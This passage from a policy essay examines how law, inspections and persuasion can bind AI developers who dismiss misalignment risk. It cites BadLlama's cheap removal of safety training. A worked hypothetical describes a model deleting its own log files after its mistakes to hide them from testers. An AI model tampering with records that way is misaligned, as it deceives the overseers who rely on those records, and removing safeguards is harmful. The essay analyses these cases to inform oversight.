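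The government has also been seeking some of the powers that Reynolds seemed to rule out. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could cover AI developers anywhere in the world if, for example, an energy company used their models. Smith (2026) criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the government could inspect these developers, require them to test their models, and penalise them if they refused. An earlier amendment, which Martin (2026) described in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds. Ministers could enforce the order against the British customer even if the developer had no office in the country. Such orders may be the most practical course for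 a country without a frontier developer, though they protect only that country's critical services.

### Weights that others modify

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run and change the model. The EU AI Act exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk, and the original publisher still has to test those. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

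Dangerous modifications can take far less than that. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, and no regulator could inspect everyone who can spend that much. They made the model comply with harmful requests, which is misuse rather than misalignment, but for a similar price a modifier can train a model towards a carelessly chosen goal or connect it to tools without any monitoring.

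The main remedy is to make the publisher of a model's weights responsible for testing the model before publication. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what someone with bad intentions could make of it. A law could require every publisher of a powerful model to do something similar, and to check how the model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards. Because publication is public, a company would find it hard to hide that it had skipped the test. But a tester can't try every modification, and new techniques will draw abilities out of old weights that, as Metreweli noted, can't be recalled after release.

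Foreign publishers are harder to deal with. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and that these models are easy to adopt and hard to control. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, thinks concern for reputation and market access may gradually lead open developers to release their models more responsibly, and that Europe could use its trade leverage to shape the norms. A government could also forbid cloud companies from offering an untested model. The publisher would lose business customers, but people could still run copies they had already downloaded.

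### Models that never leave the company

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a model for its own research without being subject to these duties. China's 2023 generative AI measures likewise apply to services offered to the public.

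California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But developers still make the assessments themselves, so a developer that dismisses the risk can send a short summary.

Internal models deserve at least as much attention as released ones. They are often more capable, they may have fewer filters, and a company that uses them to build its next model could pass their faults on to it. The obvious fix is to start the duties earlier, when a large training run begins or before staff first use the model, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. But a regulator then has to know that the model exists, and an internal model may be known only to the company's employees and the businesses that sell it computing power.

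### Going through the suppliers

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which come from very few companies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes computing unusually easy to regulate, because outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips, and block access to them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records of their largest customers, check what they are doing, and cut off those that break the rules.

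A cloud company would notice a customer doing a large training run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A law could forbid cloud companies to sell that much computing to a developer that hadn't arranged an independent test. The developer would have to comply or lose access to the chips, whatever it thought of the risk.

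The supplier would see much less of the other things a developer might do:

| What the developer does | What a cloud company can see |
| --- | --- |
| Trains a very large model | Number of chips, hours, and usually that it is a training run |
| Splits the work among several cloud companies | Only its own part, unless the companies share records |
| Modifies published weights | A small job like thousands of others |
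| Uses a model internally | Heavy use, but not what the model is doing |
| Tests carelessly | Nothing |

This method weakens over time for the same reason that legal thresholds do. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the cost of a $140 million training run falls to about $9 million in 32 months, even if chips don't get any cheaper. Some developers also own their data centres. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers would have Google checking itself. A state inspector would have to check Google instead.

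Chip makers know even less about how developers behave, because they usually can't see how a buyer uses a chip after delivery. In 2025 American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to be able to verify their location, which would help catch smugglers but would reveal nothing about the models the chips were training. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, with exceptions that have changed several times. These restrictions can limit how much computing a Chinese developer has, but they give it no reason to test for misalignment, because they apply to careful and careless developers alike and give both a reason to switch to Chinese chips. A supplier's refusal to sell makes a developer more careful only if it can get the chips by passing a test.

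## What an unwilling developer leaves undone while obeying the rules

A developer that tests an AI model only because it must may learn much less from the tests, because their value depends heavily on the curiosity of the people who run them. Some other safety rules work regardless of attitude. A guard rail, for example, will stop a worker from falling whatever the factory's owner thinks of guard rails.

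### Inspections that nobody volunteered for

Some of the best evidence that compulsion works comes from factories in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The random choice matters because many other inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so these inspections can appear to cause a drop that would have happened without them.

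The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of from firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so an inspected firm can look more dangerous just because it records more of its injuries. A regulator that judged AI developers by how many incidents they reported would have the same problem.

The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the other firms (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and 26% lower injury costs (8.3% to 51.3%). The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put firms out of business. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress that June, estimated that each inspection saved a firm and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that sum comes from executives' estimates of an injury's indirect costs,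 such as lost production.

The true effect may be smaller. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group, and the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. The same team later studied a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports a 4% fall in serious injuries at workplaces that inspectors visited, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure is conservative, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper on the federal programme, estimates a 9% fall over five years.

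*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Most of those studies did not assign inspections at random, so the lotteries give a better estimate of the size of the effect.

None of these firms had asked for an inspection, so the results don't come only from managers who were already keen on safety. But nobody measured what the managers believed. Levine suggests that inspected firms may have fixed specific violations, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. In the last two cases, the inspection would have worked partly by changing what people at the firm thought.

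Scholz (1997) reports that plants become safer after the federal agency fines them, but that the size of the fine makes little difference. If managers were only comparing q × F with the cost of a precaution, larger fines should work better. Fines may work mainly by getting managers' attention. That would be good news for laws with small penalties, such as California's SB 53, but attention probably achieves more in a factory than in an AI company. A manager who notices a saw with no guard already knows it can injure someone, while a developer can study a strange test result closely and still think it means nothing.

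### Why companies break rules

Interviews with American regulators and businesses in the late 1970s suggested three reasons why companies break the law: some calculate that it pays, some think the rule is wrong, and some are badly run and break it without meaning to. Regulators can deter a company that calculates, negotiate with one that disagrees and teach one that is incompetent, but the wrong response can make things worse. A company that sincerely objects to a rule may respond to a heavy fine by fighting every later rule in court.

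A developer that dismisses misalignment risk most resembles the company that thinks the rule is wrong. A regulator can sensibly negotiate with such a developer about methods. The developer may be right that a particular test measures nothing, and if the regulator drops that test, the developer may put more effort into the others. But they can't sensibly negotiate over whether to test for misalignment at all, because the purpose of the law was to stop leaving that decision to the developer.

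The developer's disbelief may also be self-interested, since it saves money. People who break a rule to save money sometimes convince themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable. A regulator could check for other motives by offering to pay for a test and to finish it without delaying the release. If the developer still refused, it would have some reason other than expense or delay, though that reason might be fear of the result.

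A company that has never taken misalignment seriously is also likely to be incompetent at testing for it, because few of its employees will know how. This is probably the easiest of the three problems to fix, since an outside evaluator could teach them.

Frequent inspection doesn't make companies behave alike. California officials described three oil refineries in the same county that had sharply different rates of violations, even though inspectors visited them almost every day. But several corporate safety managers said supervisors cooperated more readily when told that the law required a precaution. A legal duty to test might likewise help employees who already worry about misalignment at a developer that dismisses the risk.

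### Obeying the letter of a rule

A company can also satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) calls this "creative compliance". The company has a legal argument that what it did is allowed. Volkswagen's test-detecting software doesn't count, because the law plainly banned it.

In one of McBarnet's examples, British employers owed payroll contributions on salaries but not on shares, so some financial firms paid large bonuses in shares. After the government extended the contributions to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms began paying bonuses in fine wine.

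Another example comes from British law, which made a parent company include in its accounts the debts of any company in which it owned more than half the equity, or whose board it could choose. A parent could therefore own exactly half of another company, appoint half its directors and give each of them two votes. The parent then controlled the other company but could leave that company's debts out of its accounts.

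AI developers could do similar things. If a law required developers to test every new model for deception before release, a developer could describe its next model as an update to the last one. If it had to keep records of what its agents did, it could keep them in a form that took months to search. If it had to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, it could send every odd result to a committee that met twice a year to decide which ones were incidents.

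McBarnet finds that precise rules are especially easy to get around, because a lawyer can see exactly what to avoid. In 1989 Britain replaced its test for a subsidiary with a broader one based on whether the parent actually exercised a dominant influence. For AI, broad wording has a drawback too, because a dismissive developer can interpret a word like "reasonable" according to its own low estimate of the risk. A law could address both problems by listing specific tests as a minimum and adding a general duty to look for misalignment, with a regulator deciding what that duty requires.

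In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, McBarnet (2010) draws on about 25 years of interviews with lawyers, bankers, accountants and regulators, and argues that businesses routinely find ways round new rules. One banking lawyer said that if the law was inconvenient to a deal, "the lawyer must get round it". McBarnet therefore doubts that better wording is enough, and argues that regulators also need companies to respect the purpose of a law.

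McBarnet's work on tax and finance is probably too pessimistic a guide to cheap duties, because avoiding a rule in those fields can bring in a lot of money at once. A developer has little reason to pay lawyers to avoid a $2 million test, but far more reason to look for a loophole in a rule that could delay a release and cost it $200 million in sales.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

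Laws like SB 53, which require a developer to write its own safety framework, are what researchers call management-based regulation. Under this kind of regulation, each company has to review its own operations and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, while the government specifies neither the precaution nor the result (Bennear 2007, *Are management-based regulations effective?*).

Bennear studied 14 American states that had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals and found that plants there cut their releases more than plants elsewhere. The gains seem to have faded after several years. A plausible reason is that plants find the cheap savings when they write their first plan, then mostly copy that plan in later ones. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution prevention programmes and a 1990 federal law, also reports strong evidence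 that such measures can affect toxic releases.

These results may not carry over to misalignment. A factory that reviews its use of chemicals may discover that it is wasting materials it paid for, so even a manager who doesn't care about pollution has a reason to act on the plan. A developer that reviews how it might lose control of its AI systems is unlikely to find any savings.

Broader studies of the approach reach cautious conclusions. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) uses cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that it can work, but finds that regulators have to step in at several stages and that "good management" is hard to define. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for governments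 to depend mainly on this approach. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds little evidence that companies' internal compliance programmes reduce the conduct they are supposed to prevent.

The commitment of a company's managers may explain some of the difference between plans that work and plans that don't. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared fourteen pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Regulation had pushed all of them to install expensive equipment that made them much cleaner. But managers' attitudes predicted the remaining differences in environmental performance better than the country's rules or the company's size did. Fourteen mills is a small sample, and good results may have made some managers more enthusiastic. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea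 that a law can more easily make a company buy equipment than make people run it with care.

### What a law can specify

The same division runs through AI safety work:

| Work | What a law can require | What a developer can still leave undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running a named test | The test, the model version and the number of runs | Trying harder once the model has passed |
| Keeping logs | What to record, for how long and in what format | Reading them |
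| Reporting incidents | A definition and a deadline | Looking for incidents |
| Interpreting an ambiguous result | A written explanation and a second opinion | Taking the worrying explanation seriously |
| Looking for failures that nobody has listed | Staff, hours and a budget | Thinking of something new |
| Stopping on a hunch | Giving somebody the power to stop | Using it |

A law can make a developer do nearly all the work of running a named test, but much less of the work of searching for new failures. This is because an inspector can repeat a test and compare results, but can check little more than the hours spent on a search.

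The division can change. Before the 2026 break-ins, legislators would have had difficulty requiring a test of what a model does when a supposed simulation turns out to be real, since even Anthropic had never run one. Now that Anthropic has described the failure, a regulator could require every developer to test for it.

### Two developers and three deleted logs

Suppose a law requires developers to give each new model 500 programming tasks before release, and to report the result if the model tampers with its own records in more than 1% of them. Two companies each test a new model, and each model deletes a log file in three tasks, or 0.6%. Both companies file the same form, reporting that their model passed.

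A bug in the test software might have caused the deletions, or the model might be hiding something. With only three deletions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the result doesn't even show that the model is under the limit.

How each developer interprets the result depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose both think three deletions are 20 times more likely if the model hides its mistakes than if it doesn't. The deletions raise the worried developer's estimate that the model hides its mistakes from 10% to about 69%, and the dismissive developer's from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.2%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the worried developer investigates and the dismissive developer releases its model.

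When the worried developer's staff read the full records of the test, they notice that all three deletions happened in the 25 tasks where the log showed a mistake by the model. If the deletions were random, the chance of that would be about 1 in 9,000. Looking for many patterns makes it more likely that one will turn up by chance, but even if the staff had looked for 50, the chance of finding at least one this striking would be at most about 1 in 180. They write 1,000 new tasks in which the model is likely to make a mistake, and it deletes the log in 118 of them.

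The dismissive developer's model may have the same fault. If the developer's staff had read the records and judged the pattern 180 times more likely in a model that hides its mistakes than in one that doesn't, their estimate would have risen from 0.2% to about 26%, probably enough to justify a few more tests. They didn't read the records because, at 0.2%, it didn't seem worth the effort.

### What outsiders could add

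Whistleblower protection would help only if somebody at the dismissive developer had noticed the pattern. SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, but an engineer whose evidence is three deleted log files might not want to rely on that protection. A law could instead protect anyone who sends a regulator an unexplained test result. The regulator would receive many reports of harmless bugs, but sorting through them would be less work than discovering the pattern on its own.

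Requiring incident reports from the dismissive developer alone would do little, because it found nothing to report. Reports would be more useful if the worried developer had to disclose its 118 deletions and the regulator then made every other developer run the same 1,000 tasks. The dismissive developer would have to run them even if it saw no need to, and a deletion rate of around 12% would be hard to dismiss as a bug. Incident reporting is probably the most effective of the three measures, but it works only for faults that some developer was curious enough to find, and by then the dismissive developer's model might have been on sale for months.

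Unannounced inspections could catch the problem without another developer's help. Suppose the dismissive developer ran 200 tests last year and an inspector reads the full records of 20 chosen at random. The inspector has a 10% chance of picking the test with the deletions, or about 34% over four such visits. If the inspector instead chose the 20 from 30 tests that the model passed with some unexplained behaviour, the chance on a single visit would be 67%. Johnson and colleagues found that better targeting could also help in workplace safety, where the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

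The inspector's visit should be unannounced because a developer with a month's notice could write a plausible explanation for every oddity. The law could require such explanations anyway. If each of the 200 tests produced two oddities and each oddity took a day to explain, the work would occupy nearly two people for a year, which is little for a frontier developer. A dismissive developer might write "probable software bug" 400 times, but the inspector could then choose ten of these explanations and ask the developer to show the bug.

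Hunches are harder to deal with, because there may be no evidence to show an inspector. A law could let one named employee pause a release for two weeks without giving evidence, and forbid the company from punishing that person for it. But the company would still choose the employee, and a dismissive developer could pick someone unlikely to have hunches.

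## Who still has to be persuaded, and of what

Laws, audits, compulsory insurance and buyers' conditions can all bind a developer that thinks misalignment is imaginary. It is tempting to conclude that nobody needs to change that developer's mind. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Governments can adopt rules without developers' agreement.
2. The rules will survive developers' opposition.
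3. The people who enforce the rules will take the risk seriously.
4. A developer that obeys the rules will be careful enough.

The fourth premise is doubtful because a developer can run every required test and still ignore an odd result that a more worried developer would have investigated. The other three premises are about politics, and events in the United States in 2026 provide a lot of evidence on them.

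### Passing rules that developers don't want

States can pass such rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage them from regulating AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some from Republicans. The Illinois bill that requires outside audits passed almost unanimously.

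Somebody still had to persuade the legislators, and other measures depend on other people. Few of them have to believe that misalignment is likely:

| Who decides | A belief that would be enough |
| --- | --- |
| Legislator | AI incidents are costly, or voters want rules |
| Governor or president | Vetoing the bill would do more political damage than signing it |
| Judge | The legislature had the power to pass the law, or a careful company would have taken the precaution |
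| Underwriter | Claims could exceed the premiums |
| Buyer | A misbehaving model could hurt the buyer's own business |
| Regulator | A developer that reports no problems may have missed some |

The 2026 break-ins led many people to beliefs like these but didn't settle the dispute about misalignment. A senator who agrees with Yann LeCun that bad sandboxes caused the attack on Hugging Face can still vote to require developers to test their sandboxes.

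The regulator needs to believe in misalignment risk more strongly than anyone else in the table. A legislator can vote for a testing law once, for any reason, but the official who enforces it has to decide repeatedly whether a strange result justifies another month of testing. An official who thinks the subject is silly will usually decide that it doesn't.

Rules that people support for reasons other than misalignment may also fail to address it. In the November midterms, voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win. But a moratorium on data centers doesn't require anyone to test a model for deception. A legislator whose voters are angry about electricity bills can trade away a clause on loss of control without upsetting them. The few people who draft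 and negotiate a bill therefore need to understand misalignment better than the majority who vote for it.

### What the midterms showed legislators

Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it is unclear how much AI had to do with it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that the network's exit polls found voters most concerned about economics. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These findings are compatible if AI was one consideration for many voters but the deciding one for few. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centers, so it can't show how many voters cared about the models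 themselves.

Campaign spending is also hard to interpret. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. It is funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. The Public First network, to which Anthropic gave $40 million, wants stronger safeguards. By Gage's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

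Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so candidates' party predicted the results better than which group backed them. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The results are weak evidence that voters reward candidates for supporting AI safety, but they suggest that the industry's money can't reliably defeat such candidates.

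The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Although Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, another state legislator might still hesitate to sponsor a bill that could attract $8 million of hostile advertising. Bores was more positive, saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

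A federal law also needs the president or a very large majority. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers and every Democrat in favour, they would need this many Republicans:

| Goal | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill, including getting past a Senate filibuster | 4 | 0 |
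| Override a veto | 11 | 29 |

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light rules. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies are toning down their opposition. If Hashim is right, developers' attitudes still matter somewhat, because a president who listens to them can more easily sign a bill they aren't fighting. But they don't have to believe in misalignment risk to stop fighting it, and may just not want to annoy the new Congress.

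### Keeping the rules

Opponents of state AI laws spent a year looking for a way to override them. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

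Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of these efforts had produced a statute by the end of November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and before any court had ruled. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, is based on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since legislators had already postponed the Act in 2025. The Act was also aimed at unfair decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, rather than at misalignment. But a state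 that faced an expensive lawsuit over a misalignment test would have a similar reason to weaken its law.

California's SB 53 has survived its first year, but it is a mild law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version of New York's law before signing it. The surviving laws are largely ones that legislators and governors had weakened until the industry could accept them. They are therefore poor evidence that a law would survive if it required $20 million of safeguards, or a delay that cost a developer $200 million in sales.

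### Enforcing them

Even if Congress overrode Trump's veto, officials he appoints would enforce the law. In the running example, an expected fine of $20 million only just made the safeguards worth buying. Without any change to the law, a new head of the agency could halve the number of inspections, and with it the chance of detection. The expected fine would then fall to $10 million, and the dismissive developer would stop buying the safeguards.

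*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees among the Democrats' new tools in Congress. They can probably use these to make a reluctant agency carry out inspections, but they can't make its inspectors curious.

Legislators who distrust the enforcers can write a law that depends less on them. If developers must publish test results by a fixed date, journalists and competitors can check them even if the regulator never does. State attorneys general could share the power to sue. But outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer looked hard enough for problems, so when the law requires developers to look, it still matters whether the regulator believes there might be something to find.

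### Developers that already believe

In 2026, two employees resigned from the developers most worried about misalignment and said those developers were not reliably cautious. This suggests that believing in the risk is not enough to make a developer cautious.

Jacob Coxon quit in September after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under. He said researchers could see the dangers clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

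Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, not the company's official view. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Still, it is hard to argue that the company needs more warnings about the risk.

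In February Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 pledge not to train models without guaranteed safety measures. A company can believe in a risk and still decide that keeping a promise about it is too burdensome.

Worried developers usually justify continuing by comparing their own risk with a competitor's. Suppose a developer thinks its next model carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, but that if it spends a year on further tests, a less careful competitor will get there first with a model that carries a 7% chance. By its own estimates, waiting makes the world more dangerous. This reasoning is suspect because it supports what the company would do for money anyway, and an outsider can't easily check the 7%. But it isn't absurd, and believing more strongly in the danger doesn't refute it.

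If a rule made both companies spend the year testing, and this brought the risk down to 3%, the worried developer should prefer the rule to racing. Persuading a developer may therefore do more to build political support for such rules than to change the developer's own conduct. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First is an example, although at least one critic thinks the bill Anthropic drafted could make a dangerous release harder to stop.

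David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit a few weeks after Coxon. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. In his view, the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

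Robinson also thinks that new rules won't be enough without a change in culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson spent years preparing the kind of document that laws now require, so this view is evidence against the fourth premise.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some evidence supported this, since in the preceding weeks it had held back a new model because of problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. The News International reports that OpenAI cancelled the model, while Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes a delayed release. Anthropic searched its old records for incidents, though no law required it to.

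Belief seems to change what companies do, at least when a precaution requires little sacrifice or they have already seen the evidence for it. It does so less reliably when a precaution means falling behind competitors for a long time because of something that might happen.

### Whether rules change minds

If people come to accept a rule after living with it, a government could compel developers first and persuade them later. The best-known evidence comes from smoking bans. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. In *Reductions in Tobacco Smoke Pollution and Increases in Support for Smoke-Free Public Places* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers a few months before the ban and again about nine months after it began. Among them, support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. After the ban, 83% of the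 smokers called the law a good or very good thing.

In a year, the share of smokers who reported people smoking around them in pubs fell from 98% to 5%. Opinions also changed a lot, but less than behaviour did, and about half of the smokers still didn't support a total ban in pubs.

Massachusetts began requiring people to wear seat belts in January 1986, and voters repealed the law that November. The legislature passed another in 1994, and this time voters kept it. By then most other states had such laws and far more people wore seat belts, so Massachusetts voters may have changed their minds partly because of other states' laws.

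Motorcycle helmet laws are a worse precedent. From 1967 the US government withheld some highway money from states that didn't require helmets, and by 1975 almost every state required them. Years of compulsory helmet use did not persuade the riders who objected most. They campaigned against the penalty, Congress removed it in 1976, and within about four years more than half the states had repealed or weakened their laws.

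AI developers resemble the motorcyclists more than the smokers. They are a small, organised group that bears most of the burden of the rules, and they have much more money than the motorcyclists. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's super PACs as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. After the super PAC network did badly, it said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and would be back in 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, but this was a comment on tactics, not a change of mind about regulation.

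A small fine can also weaken a sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. A developer that used to publish thorough safety reports out of pride might likewise start treating a $1 million fine as the price of publishing a thin report.

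Experience helped persuade smokers to accept the Irish smoking ban, because they found that they still enjoyed going to the pub. A developer that has to test its models may have no comparable experience. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious fault at 1 in 10,000, and the law requires a test that catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Nearly all its tests will come back clean, and each clean result will make it more certain that testing is a waste of money.

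One alarm would raise the developer's estimate to only about 0.9%, but a second from an independent test would raise it to about 45%, and a third to almost 99%. Compulsory testing can therefore persuade a sceptic quite quickly if the faults are real and the tests are good, though not a sceptic who blames the test set-up for every alarm.

### Where to spend the effort

People who want to put all their effort into rules can point out that convincing every developer gets harder as the number of developers grows, whereas a legislature can bind them all with one vote. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and a campaigner has a 70% chance of convincing the leaders of each. The chance of convincing all five is only about 17%, and any company left unconvinced is the one most likely to release something dangerous.

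Persuasion is also slow and easy to reverse. After a year of break-ins, LeCun still had "zero concerns". A company can replace its chief executive, or the same chief executive can change course when a competitor gets ahead. Rules can be reversed too, but Colorado's retreat took a public vote in the legislature, while Anthropic could drop its pledge by publishing a new document.

The argument for persuading people inside the companies is strongest when the aim is to convince some engineers rather than the leaders. Somebody has to notice the three deleted log files before any rule about them can apply. Suppose each engineer who takes misalignment seriously has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular fault that no required test covers, and an engineer who doesn't has no chance. Five such engineers would find it 41% of the time, and ten would find it 65% of the time. The first adds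 ten percentage points and the tenth adds about four, so a few convinced engineers help more at a dismissive developer than at one that already has plenty.

To spend a day investigating a strange result, an engineer only needs to think that the result might be real and that finding out is part of the job. Persuading someone of that is much easier than persuading them to share Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk.

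This approach is weak because convinced people leave or lose the argument with a manager. Coxon and Robinson did the public a service by explaining why they had resigned, but neither can now read a test record or ask for another week before a release. A legal power to pause a release would make such people more likely to stay and be heard, so campaigners for rules can also help.

A campaigner with a limited budget should still probably spend most of it on legislators and regulators, because developers who dismiss misalignment risk won't adopt expensive precautions voluntarily, and those who worry about it can't be relied on to. But persuading a few engineers costs very little by comparison, doesn't require a Senate majority, and won't draw $8 million in opposition spending.
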